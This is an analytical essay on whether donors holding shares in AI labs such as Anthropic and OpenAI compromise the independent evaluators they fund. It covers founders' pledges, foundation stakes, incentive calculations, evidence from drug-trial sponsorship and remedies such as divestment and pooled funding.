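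It isn't clear whether any of this money has reached an organisation that tests OpenAI's models. The Foundation's first large round of grants, about $40 million, went to some 200 community nonprofits that don't do this testing. The closest known link is a payment from the company, not the Foundation. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's models. The money was for outside researchers rather than the institute's own testers.

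Evaluators' funding rules don't make clear whether they cover a donor like the OpenAI Foundation. Apollo Research refuses grants from organisations it evaluates, but the Foundation is legally separate from the company that builds the models. Such rules are better read as covering it, because the Foundation appoints the people who run OpenAI and would lose more than any other charity if a bad evaluation cut the company's value. Moskovitz and Tallinn, by contrast, have little power over Anthropic.

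One argument for letting the Foundation pay for tests anyway is that its safety and security committee can delay a release, so the committee could act directly on the findings. METR has no comparable power over any lab. If the committee commissioned the tests openly as part of its own oversight, readers would not mistake them for an independent review.

The overlap between the two boards makes this harder. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman and Bret Taylor, who chaired both. The main exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety and security committee. Delaware's attorney general had required that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including that committee's chair. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 as a director of the Foundation,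 but only an observer at the company, fits that requirement.

Because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, most of the people deciding whether to fund research critical of OpenAI would also be responsible for OpenAI's response to it. The Foundation's staff are a little more independent. At least one senior grantmaker came from outside the company, since the Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient, to lead its life sciences work.

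Selling shares would reduce the financial part of the conflict, and the Foundation would keep control because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares. If it sold half its stake at the target valuation, it would have about $160 billion whose value did not depend on OpenAI.

### The founders' 80% pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, nearly all of which is presumably Anthropic stock. The pledges are not legally binding. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion in total.

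According to Financial Express, the amended prospectus lists the founders' holdings as of 30 September, which range from 241.4 million shares for Daniela Amodei to 245.3 million for her brother Dario. The seven holdings total about 1.70 billion shares, 80% of which is 1.36 billion. The stock reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

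1.36 billion shares × $122.18 = about $166 billion

At the offering price of $83, the same shares were worth $113 billion, close to the $112 billion the Associated Press reports. The true value is probably somewhat lower, because the holdings include stock options and unvested awards, and Dario Amodei's also include shares he votes on behalf of others.

Multiplying a percentage stake by the company's market value is less reliable, because news reports use different share counts. CNA's market value of $1.63 trillion implies about 13.3 billion shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the offering implies about 18 billion, presumably because it includes options and shares reserved for staff and charities. Using the larger count, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December.

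The pledged sum is about 90 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026, though this compares a stock of wealth with one year's spending. If the founders gave all 1.36 billion shares to foundations that paid out 5% a year, the foundations would give about $8.3 billion a year across all causes. AI safety would need 22% of that to match the field's present funding.

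Evaluation costs much less than AI safety as a whole. On those assumptions, the $71 million that METR raised in six months is less than 1% of one year's payout. The founders could become the main funders of outside testing while giving almost all their philanthropic money to other causes.

Prices have moved too fast for anyone to plan around these figures. On 25 November the stock fell to $73.85, making the pledge worth about $101 billion. Over the next eight days the pledge gained roughly $66 billion, more than 35 times the field's expected funding for all of 2026.

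Little of the pledged wealth had visibly gone to charity by then. The two donor-advised funds in the filing, which Forbes linked to the co-founders' gifts, held about $260 million of stock at May's price, less than half a percent of what the co-founders have promised. They may have given more through other routes, but there is some historical reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

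### Employees' gifts and the company match

Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees donate to charity, and one for every one that newer employees donate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch. If a long-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, Anthropic adds 3,000, and the charity receives 4,000 shares worth about $489,000 at the December record.

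A nonprofit might reasonably treat a lab employee's own $100,000 as a personal gift, but the $300,000 that arrives with it is money from the lab. An evaluator that refuses company grants but has no rule on staff donations could end up with mostly company money without changing its policy. METR avoids this problem by banning gifts from lab employees.

Anthropic disclosed in its offering documents that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, at a share price of around $95, and that the match would be about $53 billion. That 2.3-to-1 ratio suggests that around two-thirds of the pledged stock qualified for the higher matching rate, and so that the pledges came mostly from earlier staff.

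Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage of the company they own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments in the figures it showed prospective investors.

The matching shares are Class N stock, which carries no ordinary voting rights. A charity that keeps them therefore has a financial interest in Anthropic's share price but almost no say in how the company is run.

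Employees had some chance to sell their shares during 2026. In February Anthropic opened a tender offer, an organised sale in which current and former staff could sell up to $6 billion of stock. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, and the sale that closed in April came to $4.7 billion, some of it from outside investors. Anthropic itself received most of the money from the November offering, in which the seven co-founders planned to sell about 23 million shares between them, worth $1.9 billion at the offering price.

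The Associated Press reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Several thousand people could then make large gifts at about the same time, and donor-advised funds are the easiest place to put them. Anthropic already works with Daffy, which provides donor-advised fund accounts. Donors can leave money in these accounts for years, so large gifts of Anthropic shares in 2027 may not lead to a large increase in grants that year.

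### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new charitable fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the money might go to established nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The fund cannot spend its Anthropic stock on lobbying or political donations.

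The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic controls its public benefit fund, which it owns outright. Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. This also exempts the fund from the rules that require private foundations to pay out a minimum each year and publish their grants. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic has promised to publish details of the fund's governance and a separate report on its public benefit work.

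The board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the first threshold at $124.50, which is $2.32 above the record price of 3 December. If each threshold is 50% above the last, the share price at the third would be about 3.4 times the offering price. If the board added shares each time, the Fund would then own 11% of the company instead of 5%, and its holding would be worth about 7.4 times as much as at the start.

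The Fund therefore gains more than ordinary shareholders do when Anthropic grows, and so would the people who depend on the Fund for grants. The board has discretion over each addition, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, chairs the Trust. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, which gives some protection against the company using the Fund to reward its friends.

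An evaluator that accepted a grant from the Fund would probably break Anthropic's rule that reviewers must not depend on the company financially. The Fund could instead pay into a pool financed by several labs and governments and run by independent people. Anthropic has said it would prefer such a pool to paying evaluators itself. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company contribute $10 million to $50 million. At December's price, $50 million is about 0.05% of the Fund.

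The table combines the four sources of Anthropic money. The employees' share count comes from dividing TechCrunch's $23 billion by $95.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $122.18 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,361 million | $113 billion | $166 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | $104 billion | Anthropic |
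| Company match | 550 million | $46 billion | $67 billion | Employees, through their own gifts |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | $20 billion | $30 billion | Employees |
| Total | 3,003 million | $249 billion | $367 billion | |

That is between 17% and 23% of Anthropic, depending on the share count used. Sultan and Shah give a figure of roughly 20%. The founders' pledges are the least certain part because they are not binding and no company reserve backs them.

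### Whether the money will favour Anthropic

Some people in AI safety expect this money to go to groups that Anthropic finds useful, and not to groups that want to stop the company. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer doubted that MIRI or PauseAI, which campaign against building more powerful AI, would receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

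The forecast could hold even if every donor acts in good faith. People who think Anthropic is reckless are less likely to work there. Those who join spend years among colleagues who share a view of what safety work is for, and when they become rich they ask advisers from the same circles where to give. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". A donor who agreed with him would fund technical research and better tests before a campaign for a pause, sincerely believing this was the best use of the money.

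Some nonprofits are already planning for the donations. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at SecureBio, argued in late 2025 that if a lot of money was about to arrive, other donors' gifts would do more good before it came. SecureBio later reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Kaufman works on detecting pathogens, and there is no sign that he influenced the review. But an expected gift can affect an organisation, and conflict-of-interest rules rarely cover gifts that haven't been made yet.

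One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed ways to test the forecast within five years. The forecast would look right if Anthropic shares supplied more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, if groups that recommended binding limits on labs grew more slowly than the rest, and if METR grew more slowly than evaluators friendlier to Anthropic. METR's $71 million is early evidence against the prediction about METR. The second test is the most useful, but groups that want binding limits could also grow slowly because many donors with no shares in any lab think a pause is unrealistic.

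Defenders' simplest answer is that a foundation can sell the shares. Suppose it holds $10 billion, all in Anthropic, and pays out 5% a year. If the stock halves, its annual grants fall from $500 million to $250 million. If it had sold the shares and bought an index fund with 3% in Anthropic, the same fall would cut its grants by only $7.5 million.

The founders can also sell more easily than before. In 2024, Karnofsky worried that selling his wife's shares could affect how Anthropic was governed. That is now less of a concern because the founders control general shareholder votes through a single special share, and each of them has one vote on how to use it. They would therefore seem to keep that control even if they sold their ordinary shares. Selling would not change their friendships or shared beliefs, though, so it addresses only the financial part of the forecast.

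Giving shares to a donor-advised fund reduces the donor's conflict of interest less than it appears to. The host charity legally owns the shares and often sells them soon after receiving them, which removes the stake in the company. But the two funds in Anthropic's filing had kept their shares, and Dario Amodei still had the right to vote them. Donors also continue to recommend grants from their funds.

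Passing decisions to independent grantmakers is a better safeguard, if there are enough of them. In late 2025 Coefficient had three people investigating technical AI safety grants, and they handled more than $140 million that year, about $47 million each. If a tenth of the founders' hypothetical $8.3 billion a year went to AI safety, handling it at the same rate would take about 18 people. One Coefficient employee estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious work of this kind. Most new donors will therefore choose among the same few advisers, at least at first.

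Coefficient's size could make that concentration worse. Berger said in July that Coefficient might "grow a lot" but that he did not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", according to the Associated Press. He and his colleagues have also urged other donors to fund work that Coefficient handles badly. Individual employees are well placed to do this because they can support lobbying groups and controversial campaigns that a private foundation legally cannot fund or would rather avoid. Donations from a few dozen Anthropic employees who disagreed with their company could make a large difference to organisations such as PauseAI.

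Recipients can also refuse the money. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, so it should gain little directly from Anthropic's staff, even though Transformer listed it among the likely beneficiaries. A refusal is harder to enforce when the money passes through an intermediary. If an Anthropic employee gave to a Longview fund that supports METR, METR would have to decide whether to count that money as an employee's gift. Longview could make this easier by keeping donations from lab staff in a separate account.

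Evaluators that refuse donations from Anthropic's staff have less money than their competitors as a result, but the donations may still help them indirectly. If the staff paid for most alignment research, Coefficient could move some of its funding from that research to the evaluators that refuse. This would work only if Coefficient wanted to give evaluators more and the alignment groups were willing to rely on the staff's donations.

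Nolan describes prominent safety researchers breaking openly with Anthropic in the weeks before the offering, when the prospect of donations gave them good reason to be polite to its staff. This is good evidence that the prospect has not silenced the field, though most of the money has yet to arrive.

### Ford, Omidyar and Nathan Cummings

At least three foundations with no special link to the AI industry have bought shares in Anthropic. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought theirs from the FTX estate in March 2024. The values below assume that Anthropic has since split each share into ten.

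| Foundation | Paid in March 2024 | Value at $122.18 if it kept every share |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $5 million | $204 million |
| Omidyar Network | $1.5 million | $61 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | $1 million | $41 million |

None of the three is known to have sold. Ford and Omidyar also pay for work that holds AI companies to account. In October 2025 they joined eight other foundations in Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops.

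Ford's Anthropic shares would make up little more than 1% of its endowment of roughly $16 billion, so a collapse in their price would barely affect its grants. The reason for the purchase is more of a concern. Ford seems to have bought the shares as a mission investment, so it presumably saw Anthropic as a company worth supporting. Any group that Ford funds to scrutinise AI labs could fairly ask whether Ford still holds that view.

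Anthropic's listing may soon make holdings like these easier to check. Institutions that manage more than $100 million of shares traded on American exchanges must report them to the securities regulator every quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic's stock are due in mid-February 2027. They should name any foundation that manages its own shares and has kept a large stake in Anthropic, but may not name one that uses outside managers.

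## Whether a donor's stake in a lab weakens or strengthens evaluation

Nobody has published evidence that a donor with shares in a lab changed an evaluator's finding. But the cases differ widely in who would profit from a more favourable report and how easily that person could influence the evaluator.

### The cases compared

| Case | Tie | Who gains personally | Could the donor or payer steer the evaluator? | What was disclosed, and when | Known effect on a finding |
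|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million grant, board seat, shared house | Advisers who worked at OpenAI | No outside evaluator; the seat gave a vote at OpenAI itself | Personal ties, on the grant page in 2017 | No evaluation involved |
| Karnofsky and METR | Unpaid adviser married to Anthropic's president | The couple, minus a non-binding pledge | Some influence through advice | On METR's website while he advised it | None known |
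| Christiano and Cotra | OpenAI Foundation director married to a METR employee | Not public | Only if she works on OpenAI tests | Marriage public; no public recusal at METR | None known |
| Bankman-Fried and ARC | $500 million in Anthropic, $1.25 million grant | Bankman-Fried | Hardly; FTX failed before ARC published its tests | Grant in 2022, details of the shares in 2024 | None known |
| Moskovitz and Epoch AI | Anthropic shares, about 96% of Epoch's itemised donations | The couple until early 2025, nobody since | Yes, by ending the grants | Transfer in late 2025; number of shares not public | None known |
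| Tallinn and METR | Anthropic shares, about 3% of METR's recent commitments | Tallinn | Weakly | Investment in 2021, grants every year; size of stake not public | None known; METR contradicted Anthropic in 2026 |
| Schmidt and METR | Anthropic shares, grant of unknown size | Schmidt | Impossible to judge | Investment in 2021; neither amount public | None known |
| Sequoia and Irregular | Shares in three labs and in the tester | Sequoia's partners and investors | Possibly, as a shareholder | Investments announced separately; sizes not public | None known |
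| OpenAI and FrontierMath | Lab paid for the benchmark | OpenAI's shareholders and staff | Yes, through the contract | December 2024, six weeks after release | None known; Epoch later reported a lower score |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Lab pays the evaluator | Shareholders of both companies | Yes, by ending the contract | September 2026, when they announced it | None known |

The last column is weak evidence that the ties are harmless. Outsiders see the published report but not the drafts, and an evaluator that dropped a criticism to please a donor would have no reason to admit it. There are also few cases, and if such ties softened one report in five, a set of ten would include no softened reports about 11% of the time.

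The funders with the most to gain from AI labs are often not those with the most influence over evaluators. Coefficient Giving could badly damage Epoch by stopping its grants, but Moskovitz says he no longer profits personally from Anthropic. Tallinn still profits, but METR could manage without him. Sequoia has a worse conflict of interest than either, because its partners profit from the labs' shares and the fund owns part of the tester. FrontierMath is the clearest case of a payer's terms keeping information from the public, and the payer was a lab.

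### What each party would gain from a softer report

Suppose a foundation owns $7.7 billion of shares in one lab and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. The evaluator is about to publish a report that will cut the lab's share price by 5%. The foundation will lose:

0.05 × $7.7 billion = $385 million

That is more than 38 years of grants to the evaluator. The $7.7 billion is the upper limit for Moskovitz's stake in May 2026. A rougher but more likely estimate is $2.3 billion, which would make the loss $115 million. Anthropic's value has risen since. When it listed its shares, 0.8% of the company was worth $8.8 billion, based on the undiluted value of $1.1 trillion in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

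A 5% fall is not large for this stock. The shares fell 13% between the first trade and the close on their first day, going by the prices in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An evaluator's report might not move the price by even 5%. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, despite METR's critical November review, but investors might react differently to a report of a dangerous flaw.

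If the foundation owns the shares, the donor is no poorer after the report but has $385 million less to give away. A donor who owned the shares personally would bear the loss, as Moskovitz would have before 2025.

Softening the report is worth the full $385 million only if the problem never comes out. Suppose it comes out a year later, and in the meantime the foundation sells 5% of its shares to pay for grants. The foundation then benefits from the 5% higher price only on the shares it sold, so it gains one-twentieth of the $385 million, or about $19 million.

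Softening could also cost the donor money. Suppose an accident would halve the share price, a loss of $3.85 billion. If hiding the flaw makes the accident ten percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $385 million, the most that softening could save. A donor who cared only about the shares would therefore want to hide embarrassing flaws but not seriously dangerous ones.

The staff who recommend grants at the grantmaker earn the same salaries whether or not the donor's stake loses value. At a 5% payout, the loss would cut the foundation's minimum spending by about $19 million a year, roughly 2% of the $1 billion that Coefficient allocated to catastrophic risks for 2026. The staff might also have to deal with an unhappy donor. But they use evaluators' results to plan their spending, so a softened report would mislead them too.

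If the foundation has $17.8 billion in total, the report costs it about 2.2% of its assets. Cutting every grant by the same percentage would take about $216,000 a year from the evaluator. The evaluator's managers have more reason to fear losing the whole grant, since even a 5% chance that an annoyed donor stops paying is an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A softer report would avoid that risk and might also please the lab, which controls their access. But if people found out that the managers had softened the report, the evaluator could lose every other donor.

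The testers own no shares in the lab and would probably gain from finding a flaw. They might still go easy on a lab for personal reasons, such as having friends there or hoping to work there. Infobae notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's judgement at least ten times as much as owning shares. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is a fair objection to anyone's account of their own bias.

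In this example, the donor's shares are most likely to influence the report through managers who worry about their grant. How much they worry depends much more on how much of the evaluator's budget the donor provides than on how many shares the donor owns.

### The case that shares compromise evaluators

Dependence on a donor is easiest to check when evaluators publish the amounts they receive. Epoch AI does, and its list of donations shows that Coefficient could do to it what the managers in the example fear. METR's dependence is harder to assess, but a grant record gives some support to SE Gyges's claim that $10 million of Coefficient's money reached METR through RAND. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, the project it shares with METR, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the grant entry.

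The record makes it more plausible that Coefficient's money reached METR, but only RAND or METR can confirm it. The amount matches, and METR is an obvious partner for such work. However, the entry describes the gift as support for RAND's own work and does not mention METR. RAND also had its own part of Canary to pay for, since METR was to get less than half of the money the Audacious Project raised.

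A manager at an evaluator might leave out a harsh sentence because a donor could dislike it, even if the donor never asked for the cut or learned of it. If this happened often, the evaluator would tend to be gentler with labs its donors have invested in. METR doesn't fit that pattern so far. Tallinn and Schmidt own shares in Anthropic, but in 2026 METR disputed one of Anthropic's main conclusions, while it accepted OpenAI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold. The comparison is crude, because the two labs made different claims and gave METR different access.

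A donor's choice of whom to fund is a more serious problem than pressure on evaluators, because a donor who picks evaluators likely to produce welcome reports doesn't need to influence them. Every report could be honest and the field as a whole still biased. Bass describes a loop in which Anthropic's growth makes its backers richer, they fund more groups that warn about AI, and the warnings grow louder whatever the facts are. A donor could also do the opposite and fund only people who think labs such as Anthropic are doing well.

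Tallinn's support for PauseAI is evidence that Anthropic's investors don't choose which groups to fund by how friendly they are to the company. Groups funded by these investors also commented harshly on Anthropic's draft bill. The investors are more likely to choose groups that share their beliefs. Donors who fear a catastrophe will mostly fund people who study catastrophes, whether or not they own shares, so tests of more ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, may get less money.

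Bak-Coleman worries about a loss of public trust, which can happen even if donors have no influence on evaluations. He is right that the appearance of independence matters, because an evaluation nobody believes is of little use to the public. But he offers no survey or other measure of how many people distrust evaluators for this reason. If METR's donors sold their shares, that would not reassure people who distrust METR because its staff know people at Anthropic.

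### The case that they help

Donors can pay evaluators now, while no better source of money is ready. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and it chose to pay Accenture itself. The 5% fall in the example, applied to Anthropic's whole $1.5 trillion valuation, would cost shareholders $75 billion, about 195 times the foundation's loss. A lab that pays its evaluator therefore has much more to lose from a bad report than a foundation with a few billion dollars of its shares.

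This is a good argument for funding evaluators through donors rather than lab fees, but it doesn't justify donors owning shares in the labs. A donor with the same money in government bonds would be a better funder. The shares help only because they may make the donor richer, as Tallinn hopes, and the donor can sell them once they have risen in value.

Donors with shares in a lab plausibly want bad news early, since they would rather fix a problem than own part of a company that causes a disaster. The break-even calculation above supports this for serious dangers. But a shareholder would ideally learn the news privately and have the lab fix the problem without any press coverage, while the public needs the findings to be published.

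Anthropic's listing also makes it risky to warn donors privately, because a donor who learned of an unpublished flaw and sold shares before the report came out could break insider-trading law. METR's team inside Anthropic should not be passing on such news anyway. Clubic reports that the team works under binding agreements, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. Under that arrangement, donors would learn of a problem when everyone else does.

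There is no sign that donors' shares get evaluators better access. METR says it has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, and Moskovitz has no stake in OpenAI. Sympathetic shareholders also did not stop Anthropic from bargaining hard. Reuters reported in October 2026, in a story carried by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open later in the talks. The day before Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

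A donor's shares in a lab could make an evaluator's criticism more convincing, because the donor is funding work that may lower the value of those shares. In the online discussion about equity, one participant made a similar point about lab employees, whose warnings might be more credible if they went against their financial interests. Another answered that this works inside a company but not outside it, since the public can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest. Many people already think labs warn of extinction because it is good for business. Bass's theory, for example, treats a donor's support for alarming research as further proof of self-interest.

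### Evidence from drug trials and other medical research

For decades, medical researchers have studied how funding affects results, mostly in drug trials. The largest summary is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which reviewed 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

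| What the review compared | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not stated |

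A risk ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 implies that about 67 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is wide enough to be consistent with a large bias in either direction.

Obviously poor methods did not explain the difference. Industry-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. This suggests that a competent test is not enough in AI evaluation, and that it also matters who writes the summary. Labs write the summary themselves when they report outside tests in their system cards.

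Smaller studies also find more positive results in industry-funded trials, but the gap is hard to explain. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive main results in 85% of trials with declared industry funding and 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant among trials that compared the drug with another treatment (85% against 71%) and among those that used a placebo or no comparison (89% against 80%). Only 37 of the 157 trials had no declared industry funding, so these subgroups may have been too small to detect a real difference.

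*Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of the industry-supported papers recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though the same researchers had earlier found a significant difference when they matched papers closely by drug and disease.

Foundation funding has been studied much less, and most of these studies count foundations in the independent group. The guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* gives examples of undue influence by governments and nonprofits, but the strongest association it cites concerns for-profit sponsors. Trials they funded had 5.3 times the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice, after allowing for how well it worked.

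There is better evidence that funders choose different questions. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* classified 509 trials in three leading medical journals. Of the trials with only for-profit funding, 80% studied drugs and none studied changes in behaviour, such as diet or exercise. Of those with only nonprofit funding, 38% studied drugs and 18% studied changes in behaviour. This supports the worry that donors decide which dangers of AI get studied, even if they never influence the results.

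The evidence on sponsorship applies only partly to AI. A drug company that sponsors a trial owns the product and often runs the study. The closest equivalent is a lab that tests its own model or pays Accenture to test it. A donor who owns less than 1% of a lab and funds a separate nonprofit is much less like a drug company sponsor. Many foundations in the independent group probably owned some drug company shares through their endowments, yet the group still reported fewer favourable results than industry did. This is mild evidence that small, indirect stakes matter less than direct sponsorship, although the group also included governments and studies with no funding.

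The direction of bias is also less certain for AI. A drug company wants trials to show that its drug works, whereas a donor who owns Anthropic shares and fears AI may have reasons to welcome both reassuring and alarming results. There are also only a few dozen outside evaluations of frontier models, too few for the kind of analysis that is possible with thousands of drug trials with comparable outcomes.

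*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing medical trial plans, treats free drugs, equipment and services as indirect financial support. By that standard, the free tokens METR receives from the labs it tests are also indirect financial support, even though it refuses their cash.

### Which remedies cut which links

The table shows which link each remedy would cut between a donor's shares, or a lab's own interests, and an evaluator's report.

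| Remedy | Donor's loss if the shares fall | Evaluator's reliance on the donor | Donor's choice of evaluators | Lab's control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing donors' holdings | No | No | No | No |
| Recusal by the donor | No | Partly | Yes, if staff decide freely | No |
| Divestment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pooled funding | No | Partly | Yes, if independent staff choose | No |
| Government funding | Yes, if it replaces the donor | Yes, but the evaluator then relies on the government | Yes | Only with legal powers |
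| Several evaluators for each lab | No | No | Partly, if their funders differ | No |

Disclosure doesn't remove a donor's stake, but it takes little effort and lets readers decide how far to trust a report. The biologic therapies study shows the limits of disclosure. In all 154 trials that had registration information, the funding declared at publication matched the funding declared at registration, but industry-funded trials reported positive results more often. Disclosure would be more useful in AI evaluation, where outsiders often can't tell whether a tie exists. One commenter quoted by Protos said it would be an obvious conflict if any of Coefficient's board members were large donors to METR. METR could say whether any of them are.

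Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The firm could see donors' names and staff relationships without publishing them all, which would protect the privacy of those involved.

Recusal by the donor removes the most direct way to punish an evaluator. In the example, the donor would still lose $385 million but could no longer decide whether to renew the $10 million grant. But staff would know what the donor owned and might act on it without being asked. A long grant that the donor can't cancel would help more. If the foundation committed $50 million for five years at the start, the evaluator could publish in the second year without fear of losing funding for the following three.

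Recusal by the evaluator is much less practical. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. But Anthropic would then probably rely more on evaluators that it pays.

Divestment cuts the donor's loss to zero and is now easier, at least for Anthropic shares, because they trade on a stock exchange. The main cost to the foundation is missing any further rise in the share price. That cost can be high: the FTX estate sold its shares for about a thirty-second of what they would have been worth in November 2026. A donor who claims to be disinterested should still be willing to consider it. Divestment would not reduce the evaluator's dependence on the donor's grant or change the donor's friendships with people at the lab.

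**Pooled funding** makes an evaluator less dependent on any one donor. If five donors each give it $2 million a year, one angry donor can take away only a fifth of its grant income. If the pool has independent staff, no single shareholder chooses the evaluators either. But pooling can hide who the donors are. The Audacious Project combines several donors' money, and it is not public who paid for METR's part. A pool could publish its contributors and their shares in labs while keeping them out of decisions about each grant.

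Labs could also pay into such a pool. Anthropic expects to invest about $200 million a year alongside Accenture, and a quarter of that would fund five evaluators of the size in the example.

Government funding avoids the conflicts of interest created by a donor's shares in a lab or a lab's fee to its evaluator. But a government can have its own reasons to want a particular result, for instance if it sees the lab as a national asset or a political opponent. A government grant also would not give METR a bank inspector's legal powers, so Anthropic could still ask it to leave.

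**Several evaluators** for each lab would make it harder to hide a problem, provided that they have different weaknesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any one evaluator softens a finding. If three evaluators act independently, the chance that all of them soften it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If the 20% comes entirely from one donor influencing all three evaluators, it stays at 20%, and the extra evaluators add nothing. Anthropic's present group of evaluators is better than that. It includes METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and Anthropic is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Tallinn has funded METR and SecureBio but, as far as is known, does not help pay Accenture. Accenture's weakness is that Anthropic pays it. METR might still reveal a problem that Accenture played down to keep its contract, if METR had access to the same evidence.

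Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which concerned experts cited by Reuters. Even if every donor sold all their shares, a lab could invite the evaluators it found easiest to work with. An independent fund or a regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators to labs, as long as the labs had to admit them.
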